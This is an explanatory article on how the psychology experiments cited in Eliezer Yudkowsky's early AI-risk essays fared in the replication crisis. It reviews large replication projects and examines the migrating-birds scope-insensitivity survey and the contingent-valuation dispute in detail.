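# How the psychology findings cited in early AI risk writing fared after the replication crisis

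## The findings that early AI risk essays relied on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, made much of the early case for taking this possibility seriously in essays published between 2001 and 2009. Much of their evidence comes from psychology. Yudkowsky cited experiments on how people estimate probabilities, death tolls and deadlines to explain why people misjudge catastrophes. He also cited evolutionary psychology, which treats mental traits as products of natural selection, to explain why a machine would not think like a human.

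Psychologists have since lost confidence in many of their published findings. In what became known as the replication crisis, they began repeating well-known experiments in about 2011, often with much larger samples, and many of the results did not replicate. Small samples had made chance results look like real effects, and journals had preferred positive results to null ones. Yudkowsky drafted his survey of the psychological evidence in 2006, before anyone had checked the field on this scale, so it is an open question which of the findings he cited replicate and which of his arguments depend on them.

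### Two chapters and a blog

The two most formal of these essays are Yudkowsky's chapters in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press volume that also covers asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Chapter 5, "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks" (the 2008 biases chapter), surveys experiments on human error. Chapter 15, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (the 2008 AI chapter), discusses the potential benefits and risks of AI. Yudkowsky wrote both as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

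The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, advertised the book to students, academics, policy-makers and professionals. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in their introduction that any sophisticated contributor to the study of such risks, "whether scientist or policy advisor", should know each of the effects in the biases chapter. A smaller audience had seen the drafts two years earlier, when Yudkowsky sent them to mailing lists for transhumanists and AI developers in an email of 4 June 2006 titled *Two draft papers*. He advised anyone reading both to start with the one on biases. He called the other "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", his name for AI built with motives that benefit humanity. That paper replaced his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* of 2001.

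Yudkowsky's case about AI starts from experiments on people because he thought that if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake, since hardly anyone wants to destroy it. In his August 2006 draft of the AI chapter, he argued that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, so the person to fear is someone confident that the button does something else. The printed chapter describes two ways this could happen. Researchers might assemble an AI from algorithms that work, without understanding how the whole behaves, and believe without good grounds that it will be friendly. Or they might think their system too weak to hurt anyone and not much care what it does. Yudkowsky thought such errors of judgement were unusually likely with AI because there are no actuarial records of AI catastrophes and no precisely confirmed model for predicting one, and psychologists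 had found that many biases grow stronger when information is sparse.

Yudkowsky also had little else to cite. In the 2006 draft he wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the global risks of AI. He considered psychology far more solid, writing that "Cognitive biases are settled science; one need simply quote the literature." The introduction printed in 2008 omits that sentence but keeps the strong recommendation to read the biases chapter first.

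The third text is the Sequences, a long series of blog essays that brought the same psychology to a much larger audience. Yudkowsky says on his *Overcoming Bias* page that he posted daily on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, from August 2007 to May 2009, and drew about a quarter of a million page views a month. He then moved the essays to a new community site, Less Wrong. The ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* gathers 333 of his posts from 2006 to 2009. Its opening sequence, *Predictably Wrong*, includes essays on availability, the conjunction fallacy and the planning fallacy, all of which also appear in the biases chapter. In the February 2015 preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky says he wrote the posts to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", and he lists five large mistakes he made in them, which concern teaching, emphasis, organisation and tone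 but not the reliability of the experiments.

### The heuristics and biases programme

Most of the experiments belong to a research tradition that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. Its central idea is that people judge by heuristics, mental shortcuts that quickly give a roughly right answer in many cases but lead to systematic errors, called biases, in others. Bensinger, in *Biases*, the introduction to the collected Sequences, uses an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones to explain how bias differs from bad luck. Someone who draws ten balls may get too many reds by chance, and a larger draw will tend to correct the error. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, every draw will tend to contain too many reds, and drawing more may not help. To find systematic errors, researchers ask a question whose right answer they know from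 logic, probability theory or a factual record. They check whether many people miss it in the same direction, and infer from the pattern which shortcut people used. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether the letter R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people wrongly chose first, because words are easier to recall by their opening letter.

### Three uses of an experiment

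Yudkowsky put this research to work in three distinct ways, and a failed replication would damage each of them differently.

One use of these findings is to explain why people neglect extinction risk. Yudkowsky says people sometimes ask him why, if some existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. He answers with a list of biases. People remember no past extinction, and they have seen films in which someone saves the world. They may get moral satisfaction more easily by giving to other charities, and they may see no alarm in others and conclude that there is no emergency. Because these biases concern how people respond to a risk, the failure of every experiment behind the list would remove an explanation for the neglect but wouldn't change the size of the risk.

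Yudkowsky also uses experiments to warn forecasters about their own methods. The biases chapter opens with an imaginary explosive, Substance P, which a strong enough radio signal would set off. An assessor asks the world's leading expert for the critical strength, hears "around 4000 terawatts", and only then asks for a range. The expert is 99% sure the figure is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure it is below 80,000. Yudkowsky objects that the expert will have started from the first number and adjusted outwards too little, which makes the range too narrow. He notes that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early and influential attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, used this method. He suggests that when an expert puts a risk at a million to one without actuarial data or a precisely confirmed model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1.

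Such warnings apply to people who predict disaster as much as to anyone else, and Yudkowsky applied one to himself. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and by the time of the chapter he regarded this as "complete gibberish". Some of the warnings, however, give a reason to move an estimate in a particular direction. He cites Tversky and Kahneman for the claim that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a probability of 90%, all seven occur with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has a probability of 10%, at least one occurs with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Human extinction could happen in any of many ways, so on this argument people will tend to underestimate its probability, though a forecaster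 could do the same arithmetic without the psychological finding.

The remaining use, and the only one that bears directly on what an AI would do, is to argue that intuitions about an AI's motives are unreliable. This argument appears mainly in Yudkowsky's 2008 AI chapter. He argues, partly from evolutionary psychology, that people predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place, which works for other humans but misleads for anything else. His experimental evidence is a 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, yet retold stories about God as if God were in one place doing one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil gave another group the same stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp, and these subjects also described it in human terms, though significantly less. Yudkowsky took this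 to show that people picture an AI as humanlike even when they consciously believe otherwise.

If a prediction about AI rests only on a feeling about what an intelligent being would want, this conclusion weakens it, and equally so whether the prediction is that AIs will attack with marching robot armies or that they will cure cancer. A claim about what a particular AI would do needs other support.

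### The inventory

The 2008 biases chapter lists more than sixty references, but each section relies mainly on one or two studies. The table shows what Yudkowsky drew from those studies.

| Section of the chapter | Main study cited | Point drawn from it | Use in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), on guesses about causes of death | People judge a danger by the examples they can recall, and nobody recalls an extinction | Explaining neglect |
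| Hindsight bias | Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), on historical events with known outcomes | The past looks predictable, so people underrate future surprises and the cost of preventing them | Explaining neglect; warning forecasters |
| Conjunction fallacy | Tversky and Kahneman (1982, 1983), on a woman named Linda and on bets with dice | Added detail makes a threat or a reassurance sound likelier when it is less likely | Warning forecasters |
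| Confirmation bias | Wason (1960), on guessing a number rule; Taber and Lodge (2000), on political arguments | Risk assessors may check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones | Warning forecasters |
| Anchoring and contamination | Tversky and Kahneman (1974), on a wheel of fortune | Irrelevant numbers shift estimates, and films may shift ideas about AI | Warning forecasters; doubting intuitions about AI |
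| Affect heuristic | Finucane and colleagues (2000), on the risks and benefits of technologies | People who like a technology's benefits underrate its dangers | Explaining neglect; warning forecasters |
| Scope neglect | Desvousges and colleagues (1993), on migrating birds | Concern hardly grows as the number of deaths grows | Explaining neglect |
| Overconfidence and planning | Alpert and Raiffa (1982), on ranges for unknown quantities; Buehler and colleagues (1994), on student theses | Experts' ranges are too narrow and plans run past their worst case | Warning forecasters |
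| Bystander apathy | Latané and Darley (1969), on staged emergencies | People wait for others to react first | Explaining neglect |

The chapter has one more section, on the rare and enormous events that the writer Nassim Taleb calls black swans. Yudkowsky based it on Taleb's books and on financial crashes, and cited no separate experiment.

Nearly all the studies concern ordinary matters such as thesis deadlines, wheels of fortune or oil ponds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed, and said there should be one. He extended the findings to human extinction himself, so even those that replicate may not apply to it.

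### What Yudkowsky claimed for the evidence

Yudkowsky expected some incredulous readers to suspect that an experiment was badly designed and that its result would vanish with some change of procedure. He had no space to answer them study by study, so he referred them to the original papers and assured them in general terms that "[t]he obvious manipulations have already been tried" and that researchers had found the results "to be robust". His August 2006 draft contains the same words.

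Yudkowsky cited experiments in which Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accuracy, but this did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. Other researchers had told mock jurors to avoid hindsight bias, to no effect. In China, Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata had offered subjects the equivalent of three months' salary, and Yudkowsky cited their study for the common result that incentives do not remove a bias. He wrote that the conjunction fallacy "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". He also recommended the programme's founding anthology, published in 1982, and said its basic results were "still standing strong".

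These assurances address the doubt that people err only because they are careless, unpaid or confused by the wording. The replication crisis raised a more basic doubt about whether repeating the original procedure with more people would give the same result. A single sentence about robustness covers about nine groups of findings, and some may replicate while others do not.

Yudkowsky also worried about how readers might use his survey. He warned that every uncomfortable truth will resemble at least one known bias, so someone who has learned the list can always find a bias in an unwelcome argument. He wanted critics to refute an opponent's factual errors first, and asked why the psychology would matter if there were none. In his example, the journalist Joel Garreau had seemed to treat a slow rise in machine intelligence as a more mature scenario than a sudden one. Yudkowsky considered the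 speed of the rise a technical question, and wrote that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". By that standard, neither scope neglect among critics of AI risk nor flaws in the scope neglect experiments would be evidence about whether the risk is real.

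## How to tell whether a finding has held up

A writer who cites an experiment can go wrong in four ways. The essay may misdescribe the study, or the original result may have been due to chance. The subjects may have understood the task differently from the experimenters, so that the result is real but shows something else. The task may also have too little in common with the danger the essay is about. A reader can tell these problems apart by asking four questions in order.

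1. Did the essay report the study correctly? The original paper settles this, since it describes what the subjects did and how large the difference between them was.
2. Does the effect recur in large, preregistered direct replications? A direct replication keeps the procedure as close as possible to the original. In a preregistered study, the researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect any data.
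3. Does the result mean what the essay claimed, or does another reading of the task explain it?
4. Does the finding carry over to the use the essay made of it? A student's optimism about a thesis deadline, for example, may or may not resemble an expert's confidence about a new technology.

Checking whether a result recurs before interpreting it saves work, because nobody needs to interpret a result that does not recur. Direct replications are also more informative at this stage than conceptual replications, which test the same idea by a different procedure. Researchers count a successful conceptual replication as support for the original claim, but they can blame a failed one on the new procedure. A claim can therefore collect many successes without ever undergoing a test that could have counted against it.

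### Why small studies mislead

Suppose a psychologist compares two groups of 30 people each. The effect size, d, is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. With groups this small, chance typically moves the estimate of d up or down by about √(2/30), or 0.26 (the standard error). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. To be significant here, the estimate must be about two standard errors from zero, which means a d of about 0.52 or more.

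If the true effect is 0.2, which psychologists regard as small, the study's statistical power, its chance of reaching significance, is only about 12%. Significant results will also exaggerate the effect. To be significant, an estimate in the right direction has to be at least 0.52, which is 2.6 times the true effect, and the average significant estimate in that direction is more than three times the true effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the psychologist would need nearly 400 people in each group.

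Publication bias, the preference of journals for positive results, spreads this error through a whole literature. If a hundred laboratories run the study and journals accept only significant results, about a dozen papers will appear, nearly all reporting a large effect. A reader who counts papers will think the effect is well established, but a later team that repeats the study with 400 people per group will find a much weaker one.

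Flexible analysis can produce a positive result even where no effect exists. A researcher may measure several outcomes, drop unusual subjects, or keep recruiting until the result becomes significant. Someone who tests five independent outcomes and reports whichever is significant has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of a false positive instead of 5%. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), an essay on Gwern.net, quotes a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists which concluded that some such questionable practices may be "the prevailing research norm". Preregistration removes most of this freedom because anyone can compare the published analysis with the registered plan.

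### What the large projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. The 270 contributors usually repeated the last experiment in an article. They used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans. Of the 100 original results, 97 had been positive. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as published, about 89 replications should have reached significance, but only 35 did (36% of the 97). The average effect, measured as a correlation (r), fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

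In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 effects replicated (50%), compared with 14 of 55 (25%) in social psychology. The Open Science Collaboration attributed the difference partly to weaker original effects in social psychology. Cognitive psychologists also more often test the same people under every condition, which makes an effect easier to detect. Effects with stronger original evidence were generally more likely to replicate. Of those with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 of 32 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 where it was above 0.04.

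In some of the 62 failures, the replication probably missed a real effect. The project calculated that its replications had an average power of 92%, but it based this on the published effect sizes, which were probably inflated. If a true effect is half its published size, a study designed for 92% power will detect it only about 39% of the time.

This project repeated nearly all its studies only once, so it gives a replication rate for the field but is weak evidence about any particular finding. The Many Labs projects instead repeated a small number of studies in many places. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects in one short computer session with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently and one weakly. The two that failed were both examples of social priming, the claim that incidental cues change later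 behaviour without the person's awareness. Nearly all the variation in results came from differences between effects rather than between samples, which weakens a common defence of failed replications, that the new subjects were the wrong sort of people.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) extended the design to 28 effects and 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, using preregistered protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance. Fifteen effects (54%) replicated, and the median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 to 0.15. In samples this large, even a very small effect is statistically significant, so the claim that consumerism undermines trust counts as a success although its d fell from 0.87 to 0.12. A drop that large matters almost as much as a failed replication when an essay uses a bias to explain why most people ignore a danger.

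The newest estimate comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that also covers economics, political science and other fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The original result recurred for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper has equal weight. The rate for psychology was also 49%.

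The median correlation in SCORE fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, these correspond to a d of about 0.52 and 0.20, the same figures as in the worked example above. The match is a coincidence, since the median original study had 206 people rather than the example's 60, but the inflation is the kind the example predicts. Tyner and colleagues also found evidence of selective reporting. They collected every claim, significant or not, from a subsample of 200 papers, and about 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant.

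These percentages depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to their own data and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which carries over any bias in the original. Some of the lowest come from measures that count a replication as a failure if its effect is either much larger or much smaller than the original.

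SCORE and the 2015 project both sampled papers from 2008 or later, so neither could have included the studies cited in Yudkowsky's 2006 drafts. For a psychological finding that nobody has retested, their results suggest starting with roughly even odds, or somewhat worse, that it will hold up, and then adjusting for the strength of the original evidence.

### Why judgement studies looked safer

There was good reason to expect that findings from the heuristics and biases programme were more likely than not to replicate, because many of its best-known effects are large. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and subjects choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. They tend to take the sure outcome when it is described as 200 people saved, and to gamble when it is described as 400 people dead. In the first Many Labs project, this effect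 had a Cohen's d of 0.60, about half the original 1.13 but still substantial. The effects for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, ranged from 1.17 to 2.42. A study with 30 people per group would detect a true effect of 1.2 about 99% of the time, so the small samples of the 1970s were less of a handicap for effects this large.

The experiments are also easy to repeat. Many consist of a paragraph and a question, which another researcher can copy word for word and a lecturer can try on a class, so a false result would have had many chances to be noticed over the decades. The Open Science Collaboration found some evidence that studies that were harder to run replicated less often. This gives more reason to worry about the staged emergencies used to study bystander apathy than about a question on dice.

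The Many Labs results cannot confirm this expectation for judgement research as a whole. Klein and colleagues chose studies for the first project that were short, simple and easy to run in a web browser, and they already knew that some of the effects were highly replicable. The project's success rate of 10 out of 13 therefore probably overstates how often judgement findings replicate.

Several judgement studies in the second project failed to replicate. In a 1993 experiment by Eldar Shafir, subjects decided a custody case between an average parent and one with striking strengths and weaknesses. Of those asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the extreme parent, as did 55% of those asked which parent should be denied it. Shafir inferred that people look for good features when choosing and bad ones when rejecting. When Klein and colleagues put the case to 7,901 people, the figures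 were 45.5% and 47.6%, a small effect in the opposite direction.

Another finding that failed to replicate came from Tversky himself, who reported with Itamar Gati in 1978 that people rate two countries as more similar when the less prominent one comes first, as in "Mexico and the United States". The original effect size (d) was 0.48, but among 3,549 new subjects it was 0.01. Belonging to a successful research tradition is therefore weak evidence for a finding, and each one has to be tested separately.

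### Repeatable results with the wrong explanation

A replication repeats the original procedure, including any flaws in it. If subjects misunderstood a question in 1983, subjects who read the same words today may misunderstand it in the same way and produce the same result. *The Replication Crisis* illustrates this with a fable from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which someone asks every person in China how tall the Emperor is and averages the answers. With a billion answers, the random error nearly vanishes. But hardly anyone has seen the Emperor and they have all heard the same stories, so the average reflects those stories rather than his height, no matter how many people answer.

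In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues repeated a 1985 study in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. Some people chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Others had a scale that started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up from there. People given the first scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours. Klein and colleagues found the same effect, with a d of 0.49, almost identical to the original 0.50.

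The experimenters had assigned the response scales at random, so the difference in answers is not evidence that one group watched less television than the other. Schwarz and colleagues explained that people treat the options as information about what is normal and place themselves on the scale accordingly. The finding is about how people read a questionnaire, and replicating it, however many times, would not show how much television they watch.

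The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a "wrong" answer might be a sensible answer to a slightly different question. To resolve it, researchers have to change the task to separate the two explanations, for instance by rewording the question so that it has only one reading. Conceptual replications are most useful here, once a direct replication has shown that there is an effect to explain. Some disputes are about the more basic question of whether the experimenters used the right standard to decide what counts as an error.

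### Five verdicts

The possible outcomes for a finding reduce to five.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Holds | The effect recurs in large direct replications at a meaningful size, and the original interpretation survives tests of the alternatives |
| Holds but means something narrower | The effect recurs, but another reading explains part of it, or it appears only under conditions that the essay left out |
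| Mixed | Good studies disagree, or some versions of the effect recur and others do not |
| Failed | Large direct replications find an effect near zero or in the opposite direction |
| Not properly retested | Nobody has run a large direct replication, so the finding has only its original support |

One failed replication in one laboratory would not be enough for a verdict of "failed", because a replication can miss a real effect by chance or through some unnoticed difference in setting. A near-zero result across dozens of samples is much harder to explain away. Even then, "failed" does not mean that the effect has never existed anywhere.

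Each verdict covers only the finding. Yudkowsky's use of it needs a separate judgement, because an argument may have support besides the experiment.

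## Scope insensitivity and the study of migrating birds

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, means valuing a good almost the same regardless of the quantity. The 2008 biases chapter illustrates it with a survey in which three groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group could save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the last 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Yudkowsky used this result to help explain the neglect of extinction risk.

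The chapter correctly reports the averages from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). However, it omits a good deal of the monograph, some of which changes what the averages mean.

### Research for a lawsuit

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year, a US appeals court ruled that governments claiming damages for such accidents could include nonuse value if they could measure it reliably. Nonuse value is what an animal or a place is worth to people who will never see or visit it. It has no market price, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, using surveys that ask people what they would pay. Exxon expected a large claim based on such a survey and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out whether the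 method worked.

Accounts of Exxon's role differ. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the team chose its lines of inquiry "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". In a preface to that edition, William Desvousges recalled that the team had responded to a list of research ideas from the company, and he thanked Exxon staff for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". He also wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass its test easily and that the result surprised him. Exxon's funding is a good reason to read the methods closely, but it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

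### What the shoppers read

In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls, and 1,205 of them filled in the bird questionnaire, which took ten to twelve minutes and was unpaid. The researchers chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the birds' migration route, so few people there would have hunted or watched these birds. Each shopper read about a plan to cover more than 250,000 waste-oil ponds in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico with wire netting. Oil companies would pass on the cost, and the shopper wrote down the most that the household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" to save the stated number of birds.

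Yudkowsky's summary omits that shoppers saw each number of birds alongside its share of the flyway's 8.5 million: "much less than 1%" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1%" for 20,000 and "about 2%" for 200,000. Desvousges and colleagues gave both forms because people in earlier focus groups had worked out the percentages for themselves. The percentages could have made answers more similar across the versions. For a shopper who went by them, the first two versions differed only by the word "much", and all three losses looked small. Each shopper saw only one version, so nobody knew that others were asked about saving ten or a hundred times as many birds. Because every version included a percentage, the data cannot show how much the percentages affected the answers.

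### How firm the result is

Answers varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations from $132 to $187, and the median was $25 in every group. The researchers discarded 29% of the questionnaires, mostly because the answer was not a number or because a zero looked like a protest, which left 288, 286 and 281 people in the three groups. Two tests that make no assumption about the shape of the data found no significant difference between the groups, and the lowest p-value was 0.145. A regression model that adjusted for respondents' characteristics gave averages of $59, $59 and $71, again with no significant difference. A second model gave $81, $80 and $123, with weak signs of an increase.

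When answers are this scattered, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. The average answer was $8 higher for the largest number of birds than for the smallest, with a standard error of about $15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −$21 to $37. For a hundredfold increase in birds, the survey is compatible with no change in the average and also with a rise of nearly half. It rules out a doubling, let alone the proportional growth that would have taken the average from $80 to $8,000.

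The averages also depend on removing 31 answers as outliers. The researchers' statistical rule deleted fourteen answers of $1,000 from the 20,000-bird group and none from the 2,000-bird group. With the outliers included, the averages are $162, $127 and $134. Trimming the highest and lowest tenth of each group instead gives $47, $63 and $62. The economist Richard Carson was a prominent defender of contingent valuation and had led the State of Alaska's survey of the damage. He fitted a line to these trimmed figures and found a significant upward slope. Even so, he conceded in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that anyone willing to trust a quick shopping-mall survey should probably count the study as evidence of insensitivity.

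The closest thing to a direct replication is a small study by David Schkade and John Payne, also sponsored by Exxon, in which 87 people thought aloud while answering the same questionnaire. The average payments were $84, $62 and $122, and the medians were $25, $30 and $50. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference. Carson reanalysed their data using the logarithm of each payment, which reduces the influence of a few huge answers, and found that payments rose significantly with the number of birds. However, he chose this analysis after seeing the data, and 87 people are too few to settle the matter. On this evidence, the bird survey itself has not been properly retested.

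A companion survey in the same malls, on centres for cleaning up oil spills, is another reason for caution about what such answers measure. When the researchers offered a price of $1,000 a year, 34% of shoppers agreed to pay it, but only 3% of other shoppers wrote $1,000 or more when asked to name their own maximum.

### The dispute over contingent valuation

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency responsible for rules on oil-spill damages, appointed a panel to judge whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. The Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired it. The panel's 1993 report cited the bird survey and made responsiveness to scope a test of validity. In a scope test, researchers offer different amounts of a good to separate groups and check whether people will pay more for the larger amount. In a later addendum, the panel said it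 would reject a survey whose estimates were "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult", a criterion that concerns the size of the response and so cannot be settled by a significance test.

Carson argued that the failures came from hasty surveys. People who answer by telephone or in a shopping mall may not concentrate, and if the questionnaire describes a good vaguely, they fill in the gaps themselves. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups paid significantly more for a larger good, including several on goods that most people would never use. In one, an Australian survey about mining beside Kakadu National Park, interviewers visited more than 2,500 people. The median payment was $124 to $143 a year to prevent major damage and $53 to $80 to prevent minor damage.

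Carson's list of significant results is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because journals prefer to publish significant results and Carson accepted p-values up to 0.10. But most of these studies were not designed as scope tests, so the researchers had less reason to look for a scope effect. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, drew a less favourable count from Carson's review. Of 22 studies that investigated scope, four found no sensitivity and two had mixed results. They remarked that nobody would be satisfied with a theory of gravity if one rock in five landed on the ceiling.

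The 2008 biases chapter cites two other surveys from this dispute, and both are weaker evidence than they appear there. In one, Toronto residents told telephone interviewers how much extra tax they would pay to protect fishing in Ontario's lakes. Daniel Kahneman reported in 1986 that they would pay almost as much for one small region as for the whole province. He published a graph but no statistical test. Carson read the amounts off the graph and found that residents would pay about 50% more for the whole province.

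The other survey was about wilderness areas in four western states. Yudkowsky, citing Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard, wrote that residents would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 areas than to protect one. Carson gives figures of $28.54 for one area and $78.90 for all 57, or 176% more, from an Exxon-sponsored survey by Peter Diamond and colleagues. The single area held about a tenth of the total acreage, so payment still grew much more slowly than the land protected. Diamond's team had also compared what people would pay for three areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They used a test that ignored the order of the sizes and found no significant difference (p = 0.42). Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the same answers using the acreage and found that people would pay significantly more for larger areas (p = 0.01).

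### How fast payment grows

Scope elasticity is the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in quantity. An elasticity of 1 means that payment grows in proportion to quantity, and an elasticity of 0 means that it does not grow. For large changes in quantity, logarithms are the natural way to calculate it. If quantity rises from Q₁ to Q₂ and payment from W₁ to W₂, the elasticity is ln(W₂/W₁) ÷ ln(Q₂/Q₁). In the bird study, the number of birds rose 100-fold and payment rose 1.1-fold, so the elasticity is ln 1.1 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.02.

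Yudkowsky also reported in the chapter, from work by Carson and Robert Mitchell, that people would pay $3.78 to avoid a small risk of death from chlorinated drinking water and $15.23 to avoid a risk about 600 times as large. Payment rose about fourfold, for an elasticity of 0.22, ten times the previous figure. Yudkowsky presented this as scope neglect, while Carson listed his and Mitchell's drinking-water research among studies that show sensitivity to scope. Both descriptions are accurate, because payment clearly rose, but by far less than the risk did.

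A more recent survey shows the same pattern. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, used answers from 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel. Each person read about an oil spill in the Lofoten islands, which came in one of four sizes, and said whether their household would accept a given yearly tax to prevent it. After excluding about a quarter of the sample, mainly people who gave no valid reason for their answer, Lopes and Kipperberg estimated that households would pay 1,086 kroner a year to prevent a spill that soiled 5 km of coast and 1,869 kroner for one that soiled 400 km. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences across all four sizes taken together were not.

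| Survey | Quantity multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original survey (Desvousges and colleagues) | 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud (Schkade and Payne) | 100 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| Norwegian oil spill (Lopes and Kipperberg) | 80 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Chlorinated water (Carson and Mitchell) | about 600 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Wilderness acreage (Diamond and colleagues) | about 10 | 2.8 | 0.44 |

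Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 for the comparison in the table, using a midpoint formula that divides each change by the average of the two values. This formula works well for small changes but not for an 80-fold one, because a change measured this way can never exceed 200%. An elasticity of 0.27 would normally mean that payment more than triples when quantity rises 80-fold, but here it rose by 72%.

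The choice of formula matters because the dispute, once about whether payment rises, is now about whether it rises enough. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train argued that a survey can pass a scope test even when its answers vary far too little with scope to be credible. One of their examples was a survey on an Oklahoma river by David Chapman and colleagues, who replied in 2016 that the critics had misread its design. Economists have not agreed on a threshold. Some accept any elasticity clearly above zero, and a 2017 review suggested 0.2 or 0.5. Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate, and their main estimate reaches it with the midpoint formula but not with logarithms. When they used a method that assumes no particular distribution of payments, payment rose only 16% from the smallest spill to the largest.

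The evidence that people do not respond to scale at all is weak. It comes largely from surveys too noisy to detect a modest response, and many other surveys have found one. There is far better evidence that the amount people say they would pay grows much more slowly than the quantity they would be paying for. This holds even in surveys that defenders of contingent valuation count as successes.

### Why payments lag behind the numbers

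Yudkowsky favoured an explanation from Kahneman and colleagues: people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how the image makes them feel. This is an example of what psychologists call the affect heuristic. The number of birds would then have little effect on people's answers, but several other ways of answering would produce the same pattern, and the bird survey cannot distinguish between them.

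While developing the questionnaires, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people in focus groups tried to guess what a programme would cost each household instead of saying what it was worth to them. Every version of the bird questionnaire described the same ponds and the same netting, so a respondent who guessed the cost would give the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The researchers added a sentence in bold type to discourage such guesses. They also let respondents indicate that they had based their answer on a guess at the cost, but did not exclude those who did.

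Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having contributed, which a small cause can supply as well as a large one. Lopes and Kipperberg tested this by identifying people who said they had answered as they would for a charity or for any good environmental purpose. Accounting for this motive raised their midpoint elasticity from 0.27 to 0.38 but did not improve the significance test results. Moral satisfaction may explain part of the shortfall in Norway, but the evidence is ambiguous.

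Value can diminish without any psychological error. People may value the first few hectares of panda habitat highly and the two-hundredth hardly at all, as Andreas Kontoleon and Timothy Swanson found in a 2003 survey. It is harder to see why saving more than 2,000 birds would add no value when the population is 8.5 million. Someone who cares about each bird has as much reason to save the last as the first. If they care only about the survival of the species, they have little reason to pay in any of the three versions, because none of the losses threatens it.

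Limited budgets prevent households from paying in proportion to scope when it varies a hundredfold, but nearly all households could pay $50 instead of $25. In the Norwegian survey, accounting for low household income did not increase sensitivity to scope.

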